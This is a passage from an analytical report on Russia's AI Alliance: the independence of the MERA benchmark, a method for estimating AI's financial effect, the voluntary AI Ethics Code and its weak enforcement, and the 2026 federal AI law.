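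GigaChat 2 Pro ranked 38th overall but 336th on the hate speech task, a result that had no effect on its overall rank. It scored 0.634 on the task, answering none of the questions about LGBT people correctly and 13.5% of those about nationalities. Random guessing gets nearly half of the whole task right, so the zero suggests that the model refused to answer or answered in the wrong form. A year later, GigaChat-3.1-Ultra scored 0.879 on the whole task.

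MERA's published tasks do not test whether a model has dangerous capabilities, such as the ability to help someone make a biological weapon, break into a computer network or deceive the people supervising it. The old knowledge tests include virology and computer security, but only as exam subjects. Text 2.0 lists no test of ethics or hate speech either, so a model can rank first in its table without being tested on safety.

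### Is MERA independent?

*Find a benchmark*, on MERA's website, describes the project as "an independent, reproducible model evaluation framework". Fenogenova and colleagues argued that cooperation between companies and universities would keep it impartial.

The author lists cast doubt on that claim. Of the first paper's 20 authors, 16 worked for SaluteDevices, a Sber company. The three who listed HSE University also worked for SaluteDevices or AIRI. The paper also thanks MTS AI, the developer of Cotype, as a partner. Sber's share of the code benchmark's authors was smaller, at 11 of 23, and others came from MTS's AI company, T-Bank's parent and Rostelecom. Only two, from Skoltech and Innopolis University, were affiliated solely with a university.

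Some of the people who helped create the MERA benchmark, and whose team holds its answers, have also worked on GigaChat, one of the models it tests. *GigaChat Family*, the paper on the model by Mamedov, Kosarev and colleagues, lists Alena Fenogenova and Artem Chervyakov as co-authors. They are also the first two authors listed on the MERA paper.

MERA's safeguards include open code, fixed prompts, and the run settings shown in each published entry. From these settings, outsiders can see that Claude had room to reason and GigaChat apparently didn't. But they can't re-score the models' answers, which are private. Sber's team ran GigaChat, its own model, while MERA's staff ran Claude.

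The ranking is the best evidence against cheating, since an organiser that wanted to favour Sber would hardly have put GigaChat 22nd or given an American rival the more generous settings. The choice of tasks could still bias the results in a less obvious way. A quarter of the tests in Text 2.0 cover Russian language and culture, which may help Russian models, though a Russian benchmark has good reason to include these subjects. MERA is better described as an industry benchmark with open methods than as an independent one, and it would be more convincing if an organisation without a competing model held the test answers.

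### Standards for business

The Alliance also tries to standardise how companies choose AI projects and count the benefits. Its oldest tool for this is the case library. The Alliance calls inclusion in the library a "quality mark" for mature technology with a proven effect, and promises "multi-stage verification". Its home page doesn't describe the stages or the evidence a company must supply, so readers have to rely on the judgement of the companies that award the mark.

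A larger public catalogue, the case showcase, opened on 31 July 2026. The Alliance says the catalogue is free to use and contains dozens of completed projects and more than 5,000 potential uses of AI, sorted by industry.

The six industry clubs work out common positions and technical requirements for their fields. The telecoms club, which first met on 22 April 2026, has the most concrete published plan. The AI Alliance (2026) reported that the club's members would compile standards for AI infrastructure, study the Russian market for computing power and publish a method for estimating AI's contribution to the industry. They also discussed shared databases for training Russian models, which would revive part of the 2023 plan.

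Of the Alliance's methods, the one for estimating AI's financial effect has progressed furthest. The Alliance developed it with the FinTech Association, a Russian industry body, and at AI Journey on 20 November 2025 financial companies signed a memorandum recognising it. More than ten financial companies have adopted the method, according to the AI Alliance (2026), which outlined it after a meeting at Alfa-Bank in June 2026. The same account lists Alfa-Bank and Rostelecom, which were both at the meeting, among the Alliance's members.

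A company first describes a "world without AI", meaning what would have happened anyway. It then sorts the gains into eight types, each linked to its profit-and-loss account or balance sheet, and removes any that it has counted twice. Finally it works out three standard measures: the return on investment, the payback period and the net present value. In their usual form, the first and last are:

ROI = (total gains − total costs) / total costs

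NPV = Σ (gainsₜ − costsₜ) / (1 + r)ᵗ

Here t is the year and r is the discount rate, which makes later money worth less than money today.

Suppose a bank's call centre costs 100 million roubles a year, and an AI system cuts this to 80 million. If a new website would have cut the cost to 95 million anyway, only 15 million of the saving is due to the AI. If the system costs 30 million to install and 3 million a year to run, the net gain is 12 million a year, and the bank recovers its investment in two and a half years. Over five years, the system saves 75 million and costs 45 million, so the ROI is (75 − 45) / 45, or 67%. At a discount rate of 15%, the five-year NPV is about 10 million roubles.

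If the bank had ignored the website, it would have put the yearly net gain at 17 million and the NPV at about 27 million. The result depends heavily on what would have happened without AI, and the company that wants to show a success makes that estimate itself. At the June meeting, Mikhail Vasilyev of Alfa-Bank recommended A/B tests, in which some customers or staff use the AI system and others don't. These tests replace part of the guesswork with measurement. The Alliance's account mentions no outside audit of the results. It also gives an estimate of 475 billion roubles for AI's yearly effect at Sber, based on public data and company reports, but doesn't show the calculation.

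The Alliance is now extending the method under the name AFIINA, the "Atlas of Financial Effects of AI: New Assets". AFIINA will have a common core and separate parts for finance, retail, transport, farming, energy and manufacturing, and telecoms. It adds strategic and systemic levels to the financial level, to suit companies with different amounts of experience. The AI Alliance (2026) still described it as work in progress in July 2026.

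These are all voluntary agreements between companies, even where the Alliance calls them standards. A federal agency, Rosstandart, approves Russia's official national standards, which are called GOST R. Those are usually voluntary too, but they have a formal status that the Alliance cannot confer. The Alliance does not present MERA or its financial method as a GOST, and in announcing them it claimed no role in drafting one. The role it does claim in making state rules is its work on the AI bill.

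## What do its ethics code and declarations require?

Members of the Alliance signed its AI Ethics Code on 26 October 2021, almost five years before Russia's parliament passed the AI bill. The code is voluntary and covers anyone who builds, sells or uses civilian AI. Later declarations and guidelines extend it to generative AI, robots, medicine and exports.

### How the Code came about

The drafters spent a year looking for a compromise between the state, researchers and business, according to *Discussions on Artificial Intelligence Ethics* (Abramova, Milyaeva and colleagues, 2021), a survey from the Moscow university MGIMO. The AI Alliance says the Presidential Administration, the government's Analytical Center and the Ministry of Economic Development supported the work. The drafters also presented the text at the upper house of parliament and at the Civic Chamber, a consultative body.

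The six founders and other companies and research organisations signed the Code at a forum on AI ethics. Sergey Kiriyenko, first deputy head of the Presidential Administration, and Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Chernyshenko attended. Alexander Vedyakhin said that Sber "had considerably contributed" to the Code.

The Code was never a purely private initiative, given how much the Russian state helped with the text, but the state left the companies to run the scheme. China had taken a more direct route a month earlier, when a committee at its science ministry published a code for every organisation using AI in the country.

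### Six principles

The Code addresses "AI actors", a group that takes in developers, data suppliers, customers, operators and even the people who write AI regulations. The AI Alliance's *Artificial Intelligence Code of Ethics* sets out six principles for them, in language of varying strength:

| Principle | Strongest wording | Weaker wording |
|---|---|---|
| Protect people's interests and rights | "Must" know and obey Russian law | "Encouraged" to assess risks and to create tools that detect discrimination |
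| Take responsibility when creating and using AI | "Must" protect personal data; systems capable of purposeful harm are "unacceptable" | "Encouraged" to tell users they are dealing with AI |
| Humans answer for the consequences | A person "must always be responsible" | "Encouraged" to settle who is responsible at each stage |
| Use AI where it benefits people | "Must" use systems for their stated purpose | "Should" promote safe and ethical AI |
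| Put AI's development above competition | "Should" compare systems fairly | "Encouraged" to warn each other of critical vulnerabilities |
| Be open about what AI can do and its risks | None | "Encouraged" to give users credible information on harms and limits |

The Code's strongest demands contain little that was new, since companies already had to obey the law and protect personal data. Its introduction limits the Code to matters that the law does not yet regulate. The principle on openness has "maximum transparency" in its title but contains nothing stronger than encouragement. Signatories agree only to follow the Code's "recommendations", so even the provisions that use "must" are advisory.

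Under the Code, developers should check that their algorithms and data "do not intentionally discriminate". Most unfair models discriminate unintentionally because they copy patterns in old data, and the Code only encourages developers to look for this kind of unfairness. A company may also treat groups of users differently if it openly declares the rule for doing so.

### Harm, supervision and "strong" AI

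The Code covers only systems "used exclusively for civil (not military) purposes". Read literally, this leaves out any system with both civilian and military users, such as an image-recognition model that a developer sells to farms and to the army. The Code also does not restrict signatories from passing civilian technology to the military, the practice that Canada cited when it sanctioned the Alliance.

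Clause 2.4 comes closest to a prohibition. It rules out any application of an AI system "capable of purposefully causing harm" to life, health, property or the environment, from the design stage onwards. It is hard to know how to apply this, because the Code doesn't define "capable" or "purposefully" and gives no test. The ban covers any general-purpose model that could help someone poison people if "capable" is the important word, but only systems built to do damage if "purposefully" is. Many of those systems are weapons, which the Code already excludes because it is limited to civilian uses.

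Developers and operators should ensure "comprehensive human supervision" of every system, to an extent that depends on its purpose. A person should be able to cancel the system's decisions, "and (or)" the operator should prevent it from making socially and legally significant ones, "where reasonably applicable". Because of the "(or)", a bank could let a model refuse loans and still comply, provided that somebody can reverse a refusal.

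The Code also provides for outside risk assessment, but with so many conditions that few developers would feel obliged to seek it. In special cases, it encourages developers of critical applications to involve a neutral third party or an official body, provided that the assessment does not harm the system's performance or security and protects the developer's trade secrets.

Clause 2.9 has the most ambitious title, "Control of the recursive self-improvement of AISs" (AI systems). Recursive self-improvement means that an AI system helps to build a better version of itself, which builds a better one still, possibly faster than people can check the results. Only the title mentions recursive self-improvement. The clause's text encourages cooperation in identifying ways to create universal or "strong" AI and in preventing the threats it may carry, and says the use of such technology "should be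 under the control of the state".

The clause does acknowledge the danger, but it gives laboratories little to act on. It sets no threshold at which a developer should stop or notify anyone. It also puts the *use* of strong AI under state control but not its development, although a self-improving system could become uncontrollable in the laboratory before anyone had decided to use it.

### The version for foreign signatories

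The Alliance later produced an international version, the *AI Ethics Code*, with the same six principles. It replaces references to Russian law with "national legislation", which for a signatory in Ghana means Ghanaian law. It omits the list of Russian documents on which the original is based, including the National Security Strategy, and two references to national priorities. It also changes the aim of a "national school" of AI development to an "international" one.

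Some wording also changes in strength. Systems capable of purposeful harm go from "unacceptable" to "prohibited", while fair comparison of rival systems goes from "should" to "encouraged". The 2021 English text is a translation, so some of these differences may come from the translators.

The changes make clause 2.9 ambiguous. In the 2021 text, "the state" that should control general AI was plainly Russia. In the international text, it could be the developer's state, the user's, or each state on its own territory, and a powerful model available online would involve all of them. The international text also has a gap where the original named the Alliance as the body running the Commission and its secretariat. The gap may be a blank for each country to fill in, or a printing error.

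### The Commission and what it can do

Each signatory is supposed to appoint an ethics officer, preferably on joining or within two months. The Commission admits new signatories, keeps the public register and issues recommendations. Its chairman, Andrey Neznamov, heads Sber's Center for Human-Centric AI and is secretary general of the AI Alliance Network, which organised the AI Horizons sessions.

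The Code's website listed 23 Commission members in April 2026. Neznamov was the only one from Sber. Other members came from Yandex, MTS and the Alliance's own staff, and there were also academics, lawyers, medical specialists and an official from the government's Analytical Center. No member represented a consumer or human-rights organisation. Neznamov also belongs to the working group, one of the Commission's seven, that is responsible for assessing whether signatories comply.

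The Commission has issued recommendations on self-driving cars, recommendation services, the transparency of algorithms and digital simulations. It has also published an answer on whether people should always know that they are dealing with AI. It called disclosure "desirable" but said it should not be a universal requirement, because in many situations it is unjustified or the use of AI is already obvious.

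Suppose a bank's AI system phones a customer about a late loan payment in a voice that sounds human. The call affects the customer's rights, so clause 2.5 encourages the bank to disclose that the caller is a machine and to let the customer end the conversation. The use of AI is not evident here, but the bank could still decide that disclosure was "unjustified", since the answer doesn't specify when that applies.

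If the bank kept quiet, the customer could report it through a form on the website, and the Commission promises to review the report and reply. The Commission could tell the bank it was wrong, but the Code gives it no power to fine the bank, remove it from the register or order a change. The website's news archive, which goes back to 2021, contains no report of a complaint being upheld or a signatory being removed.

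### From 30 signatories to 1,294

About 30 organisations had signed the AI ethics code by November 2021, more than 200 by 2023 and more than 400 by the summer of 2024. Another 423 signed at a technology congress on 18 September 2024. The AI Alliance's *TechCongress hosts mass signing of AI code of ethics* (2024) records that the head of a presidential department attended. According to DataGuidance's legal news item *Russia* (2024), the government's National Center for AI announced the signatures.

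The code had over 900 signatories by June 2025, more than 80 of them foreign, according to the AI Alliance's *AI Code of Ethics expands international recognition* (2025). Thirty-three of the foreign signatories had just joined at the Global Digital Forum in Nizhny Novgorod. They came from 22 countries, mostly in Africa and Asia. The website's count in April 2026 was 1,294.

Judging by the total, the Alliance and the government are good at recruiting. An organisation joins by sending in a signed form, and nobody has published a count of how many signatories appointed an ethics officer or changed a product. When the register doubled in a day at an event with officials present, some of those joining probably cared as much about their relations with the state as about the ethics of their algorithms.

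### Is a voluntary code worth having?

The Code is not binding. A company that breaks it risks some embarrassment at most, and those who would have to criticize it publicly include its competitors and business partners.

The Code's defenders reply that the alternative in 2021 was a hasty law or no rules at all. Abramova and colleagues argued that hurried legislation on a poorly understood technology could hold back progress, and that soft rules are easier to adapt to each industry. Abramova later joined the Commission. Ibragimov, Suragina and Churilova (2021), in the law article *Этика и регулирование искусственного интеллекта*, saw great potential in ethics "in common with law and standardisation". Elena Suragina is listed on the Code's website under MTS. The argument about speed still applies. In October 2026 Valentin Malykh, who works on language models at an MTS company, told Российская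 газета that leading models now come out every week, while a bill took about six months to pass the last State Duma, the lower house of parliament.

That is a good reason to have a code early, but a weaker one for leaving the Code without checks, because the Commission could publish compliance reports or remove offenders without waiting for parliament. The law article recommends ethics as one tool among several, so it doesn't support replacing law with ethics.

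The Code contains one possible incentive, which is that "joining and following" it "may be taken into account" when an organisation receives support measures. This could matter more than any of the six principles to a company hoping for a grant or a state partner. A funder can check a public register to see who has joined, but there is no published record of who has followed the rules. Unless the compliance group provides one, the clause mostly rewards organisations for joining.

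### Declarations, guidelines and a medical code

The AI Alliance's *Declaration on responsible use of generative AI*, dated 13 March 2024, covers services for the public and the interfaces developers use to access a model. It is presented as a continuation of the Code and, like the Code, is limited to civilian uses. MTS AI, a signatory, lists the declaration's principles as safety, transparency, ethical handling of sensitive topics, action against misuse and unreliable information, and teaching users what the models can and cannot do.

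At the AI Journey conference in 2024, the Alliance presented a white paper on AI ethics that sets out 42 problems with practical cases. More than 90 experts contributed, according to the Global Digital Forum's *From Principles to Practice* (2025). At the same conference, on 12 December, the first companies signed guidelines for general-purpose robots, which the AI Alliance (2024) described as principles for creating and operating such robots ethically. A separate code for AI in medicine and healthcare followed on 25 April 2025.

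The Code's website also lists a declaration on the responsible export of AI and software, near an item titled "AI Alliance members push for easier exports of AI technology". Responsible exports and easier exports are compatible aims, since a reputation for responsibility helps an exporter, but they give the Alliance a commercial reason to promote its ethics abroad.

### "Controlled autonomy"

By 2026 the Alliance's members were selling AI agents, programs that carry out tasks with little supervision. At the Shanghai conference that July, they showed a platform on which agents from different companies negotiate with each other, and a "self-developing" agent called GigaAgent. Alexander Vedyakhin described the members' approach as "controlled autonomy" (AI Alliance, *Alexander Vedyakhin*, 2026).

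Vedyakhin said agents should establish a record of reliability on routine tasks before moving into critical infrastructure. He said the consequences of mistakes are too serious in healthcare and complex production chains. This order is sensible, but he did not give a maximum acceptable error rate or name anyone outside the company who would check the record.

Sber already goes further than the phrase suggests. Vedyakhin contrasted booking tickets, where a mistake costs little, with issuing a loan, where it costs many times more. He then gave the example of a corporate loan that Sber issued at the end of 2025 with no employee involved between the application and the decision. Issuing a loan is a legally significant decision, so under the Code somebody should at least have been able to cancel it, but Vedyakhin did not say whether anyone could.

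He also said that today's models cannot set their own goals, so the task was practical AI rather than a race for artificial general intelligence. This is only partly reassuring, because an agent told to get the lowest price can still choose harmful ways of getting it. And a "self-developing" agent, even if the label turns out to mean something modest, is the sort of product that clause 2.9 should control according to its title, but the clause contains no controls.

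### From the Code to the law

In February 2026 President Putin created a commission on AI development. According to Meduza's *Putin appoints FSB chief, defense minister and his ex-bodyguard* (2026), its members include Sber's Herman Gref, several ministers and the director of the FSB, and its mandate covers analysing AI's "key risks and threats" and coordinating measures against them. Vedyakhin says that heads of Alliance companies lead key working groups in the commission.

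The AI bill, on which the Alliance had argued for business interests, changed considerably before parliament passed it. The first version covered the whole AI market and divided liability in detail among the participants, according to *The First Dedicated Law Concerning AI* (2026), a summary by the law firm Pepeliaev Group. By June the drafters had dropped compulsory labels for AI content and postponed the liability rules, www1.ru's *AI Law "Lost its Teeth"* (2026) reports. These changes suit the Alliance's members but don't prove its influence, because a presidential council on civil law had also criticised the original draft, according to Denuo's *State Duma adopts draft law on regulation of Artificial Intelligence* (2026).

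The State Duma passed the bill on 8 July and the upper house on 17 July. The bill became Federal Law 243-FZ on 26 July. The law applies to large foundation models, meaning general-purpose models with at least a billion parameters that can serve as a basis for other software.

The law creates two privileged categories of model. The developer of a "sovereign" model must control every stage of the work and be able to reproduce the training, while a "national" model may use open-source components. Both must have a Russian-controlled developer, use data centres in Russia and conform to "traditional Russian spiritual and moral values". Sber, which the state controls, meets the ownership requirement.

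The law lets the government decide where only these models are allowed. Deputy Prime Minister Dmitry Grigorenko told the broadcaster Vesti in September that the law introduces no bans. That is hard to reconcile with a power to exclude foreign models from whole sectors, even though models in use there on 1 March 2027 can stay until September 2032 as long as their data remains in Russia (sl.legal, *Russia adopted its first AI law*, 2026).

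The safety duties apply only to developers of sovereign and national models. From March 2027 they must take security measures, set operating rules and keep documents that let others judge whether the model is safe to use. A developer can avoid these duties by not seeking the status. The Code's clause on support similarly places obligations on those who seek the benefits. Neither law firm lists a duty to test for dangerous abilities. Labels remain optional for users, though large websites must make them available. The law provides for liability but does not yet set specific penalties.

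The law also treats military AI separately. Other laws and presidential acts may set special rules for AI in defence, state security, policing, road safety and public administration, according to the Moscow city news agency. The law's definition of AI refers to a system's ability to improve its own functions, but only to describe the technology.

The main provisions took effect on 1 September 2026, and in October the digital ministry was preparing six decrees on the details. Российская газета reported on a separate expert draft on the safe use of AI, which would create a register of trusted systems, let people refuse to deal with AI in certain cases and require a human to review significant decisions. The Code has recommended weaker versions of the last two measures since 2021. If parliament passed the draft, some of the Alliance members' voluntary commitments would become legal obligations.
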